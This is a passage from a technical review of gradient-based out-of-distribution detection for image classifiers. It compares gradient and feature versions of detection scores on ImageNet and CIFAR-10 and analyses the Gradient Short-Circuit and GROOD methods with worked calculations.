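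Wu and colleagues then use the low-dimensional gradient in place of the feature vector in existing detectors. Their results are the most extensive comparison of gradient and feature versions of the same scores. The table shows average FPR95 on the ImageNet suite, first with features and then with gradients. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the energy score, and KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images.

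| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.8 → 32.4 | 70.5 → 58.4 | 63.2 → 52.8 | 46.1 → 41.0 |
| Energy | 57.5 → 27.9 | 58.9 → 55.1 | 50.4 → 50.6 | 29.2 → 26.9 |
| ReAct | 30.7 → 23.0 | 50.1 → 45.5 | 43.5 → 40.7 | 33.3 → 23.8 |
| KNN | 56.3 → 43.4 | 86.5 → 65.3 | 88.9 → 70.0 | 60.4 → 56.3 |

Gradients were better in 15 of the 16 comparisons. This is the strongest evidence for gradients among the direction-based methods, but it has three weaknesses.

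The ResNet-50 results depend heavily on the Places images, on which every gradient version except KNN and the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 0.00%. Most of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked contain ImageNet objects, so a detector of unfamiliar content should accept many of them. Rejecting all of them suggests that the gradients responded to something other than content, or that something went wrong in that run. Nothing similar happened with the other three networks or on SUN, which contains similar scenes. Wu and colleagues attributed the result to a large difference between the two datasets in gradient space, which they illustrated with the gradients of two images.

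Without Places, the ResNet-50's average FPR95 for ReAct is 29.8% with features and 30.7% with gradients, so the gain from using gradients disappears. The MSP still improves from 62.5% to 43.2%, and the energy score from 54.8% to 37.2%.

Another weakness is that the gradient versions of the MSP, the energy score and ReAct use a newly trained classifier, while the feature versions use the network's original one. Wu and colleagues train the new linear classifier on the low-dimensional gradients of 50,000 training images and compute the scores from its outputs. Some of the improvement could come from this classifier. Training the same classifier on activations would show how much, and those activations should come from every layer because the gradients do.

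KNN needs no classifier, so its feature and gradient versions are easier to compare. But the feature version's average AUROC was 51.0% on MobileNet-v2 and 47.1% on DenseNet-121, which is no better than guessing, so beating it there is weak evidence that gradients help. On the ViT, where the feature version worked, gradients raised the AUROC from 84.1% to 84.5%. On the ResNet-50 without Places, they lowered it from 87.8% to 85.1%.

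The CIFAR-10 results are cleaner, and the gradient's advantage depends on the subspace. With a ResNet-18, KNN had an average FPR95 of 27.6% on features, 21.6% on gradients in a 200-dimensional PCA subspace, and 39.1% on gradients in the subspace of the ten class averages. Finding the PCA subspace took 14 hours, compared with about 20 seconds for the class averages. All the ImageNet results use class averages because PCA on whole-network gradients takes so much computation.

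Wu and colleagues also measured how much of each gradient lay outside the subspace. With a 200-dimensional subspace, the part outside was 8% as long as the full gradient for CIFAR-10 test images and 87% as long for SVHN images, so the gradient's direction clearly separated the two sets. They did not report the same measurement for activations, which might separate these two sets just as well.

The same measurements cast doubt on the assumption that one direction per class is enough to describe training gradients. With ten PCA directions for ten classes, about 60% of the length of a CIFAR-10 gradient remained outside the subspace. These measurements used normalised gradients of the whole network, and gradients of the classifier weights, which GradPCA uses by default, may behave differently.

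Adding the feature and gradient scores together improved detection a little further, lowering FPR95 for KNN on CIFAR-10 from 21.6% to 20.2%. This suggests that the gradients did not fully replace the features, but it doesn't show that the gradients hold information missing from the activations of earlier layers.

### Gradients with respect to features and prototypes

*Gradient Short-Circuit* takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features rather than the weights. It then changes the features with the largest gradients and recomputes the output. The idea is that a few features may account for the model's high confidence on an unfamiliar image, whereas many features support its prediction on a familiar one.

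If only the final linear layer follows the features, the gradient of the logit $f_c$ is the vector of weights for class $c$:

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h_i} = W_{ic}$$

It is the same for every image the network assigns to class $c$. It can be read from the stored weights without backpropagation, and the set of features to change can be prepared once per class.

For a class with weights (0.4, −0.3, 0.7, 0.1), two images with features (3, 0, 0.7, 2.1) and (0, 0, 2.7, 0.1) both have a logit of 1.9. Setting the feature with the largest weight to zero lowers the first image's logit to 1.41 and the second's to 0.01. The drops differ because the activations differ, even though the gradient of the logit with respect to the features is the same for both images.

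*Gradient Short-Circuit* also allows rules that use a small step $\alpha$ along the normalised gradient. Subtracting a step of fixed size is less useful because, with a single linear layer, it changes every logit by an amount that depends only on the predicted class. This shifts the scores of whole classes relative to each other but can't change how images with the same predicted class rank by top logit. If the method is applied to features several layers earlier, the gradient varies with the active neurons and these simplifications no longer hold.

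The appendix to *Gradient Short-Circuit* proves that the top logit falls sharply if an OOD image's confidence depends on a small number of features. One can investigate empirically whether real OOD images meet that condition by examining the products $W_{ic}h_i$, which show how much each feature contributes to the logit.

*GROOD* (2023) represents each class by a prototype, a point in feature space, and adds an artificial prototype for OOD inputs. It computes logits from the distances to all the prototypes and takes the gradient with respect to the OOD prototype. According to Seleznova and colleagues, the score is the distance from this gradient to the nearest training gradients.

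A short calculation shows what such a gradient contains. Let the logits be negative squared distances to the prototypes, let $c_o$ be the OOD prototype and $p_o$ its softmax probability, and use a cross-entropy loss whose label is one of the real classes. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_o} = 2\,p_o\,(h - c_o)$$

If the logits use plain distances instead, the gradient is $p_o$ times a vector of length 1. In both cases the gradient follows directly from $h$ and the prototypes.

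$p_o$ is close to zero for images near a class prototype, which pulls their gradients together near the origin. For example, with one class prototype at 0 and an OOD prototype at 2 on a line, moving an image from 0 to 0.2 changes its gradient by 0.07, while moving it from 0.8 to 1.0 changes it by 0.26. If $p_o$ were the same for every image, distances between these gradients would be proportional to distances between features, and the method would be ordinary nearest-neighbour detection.

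The gradient therefore compresses distances among clearly familiar images and stretches them near the boundary. This may be why *GROOD* reports an advantage on OOD images that resemble the training classes. If so, its benefit would come from the OOD prototype and the rescaling, and one can apply both directly to the features. Running the same nearest-neighbour search on $h$, with and without the factor $p_o$, would measure how much the rescaling adds.
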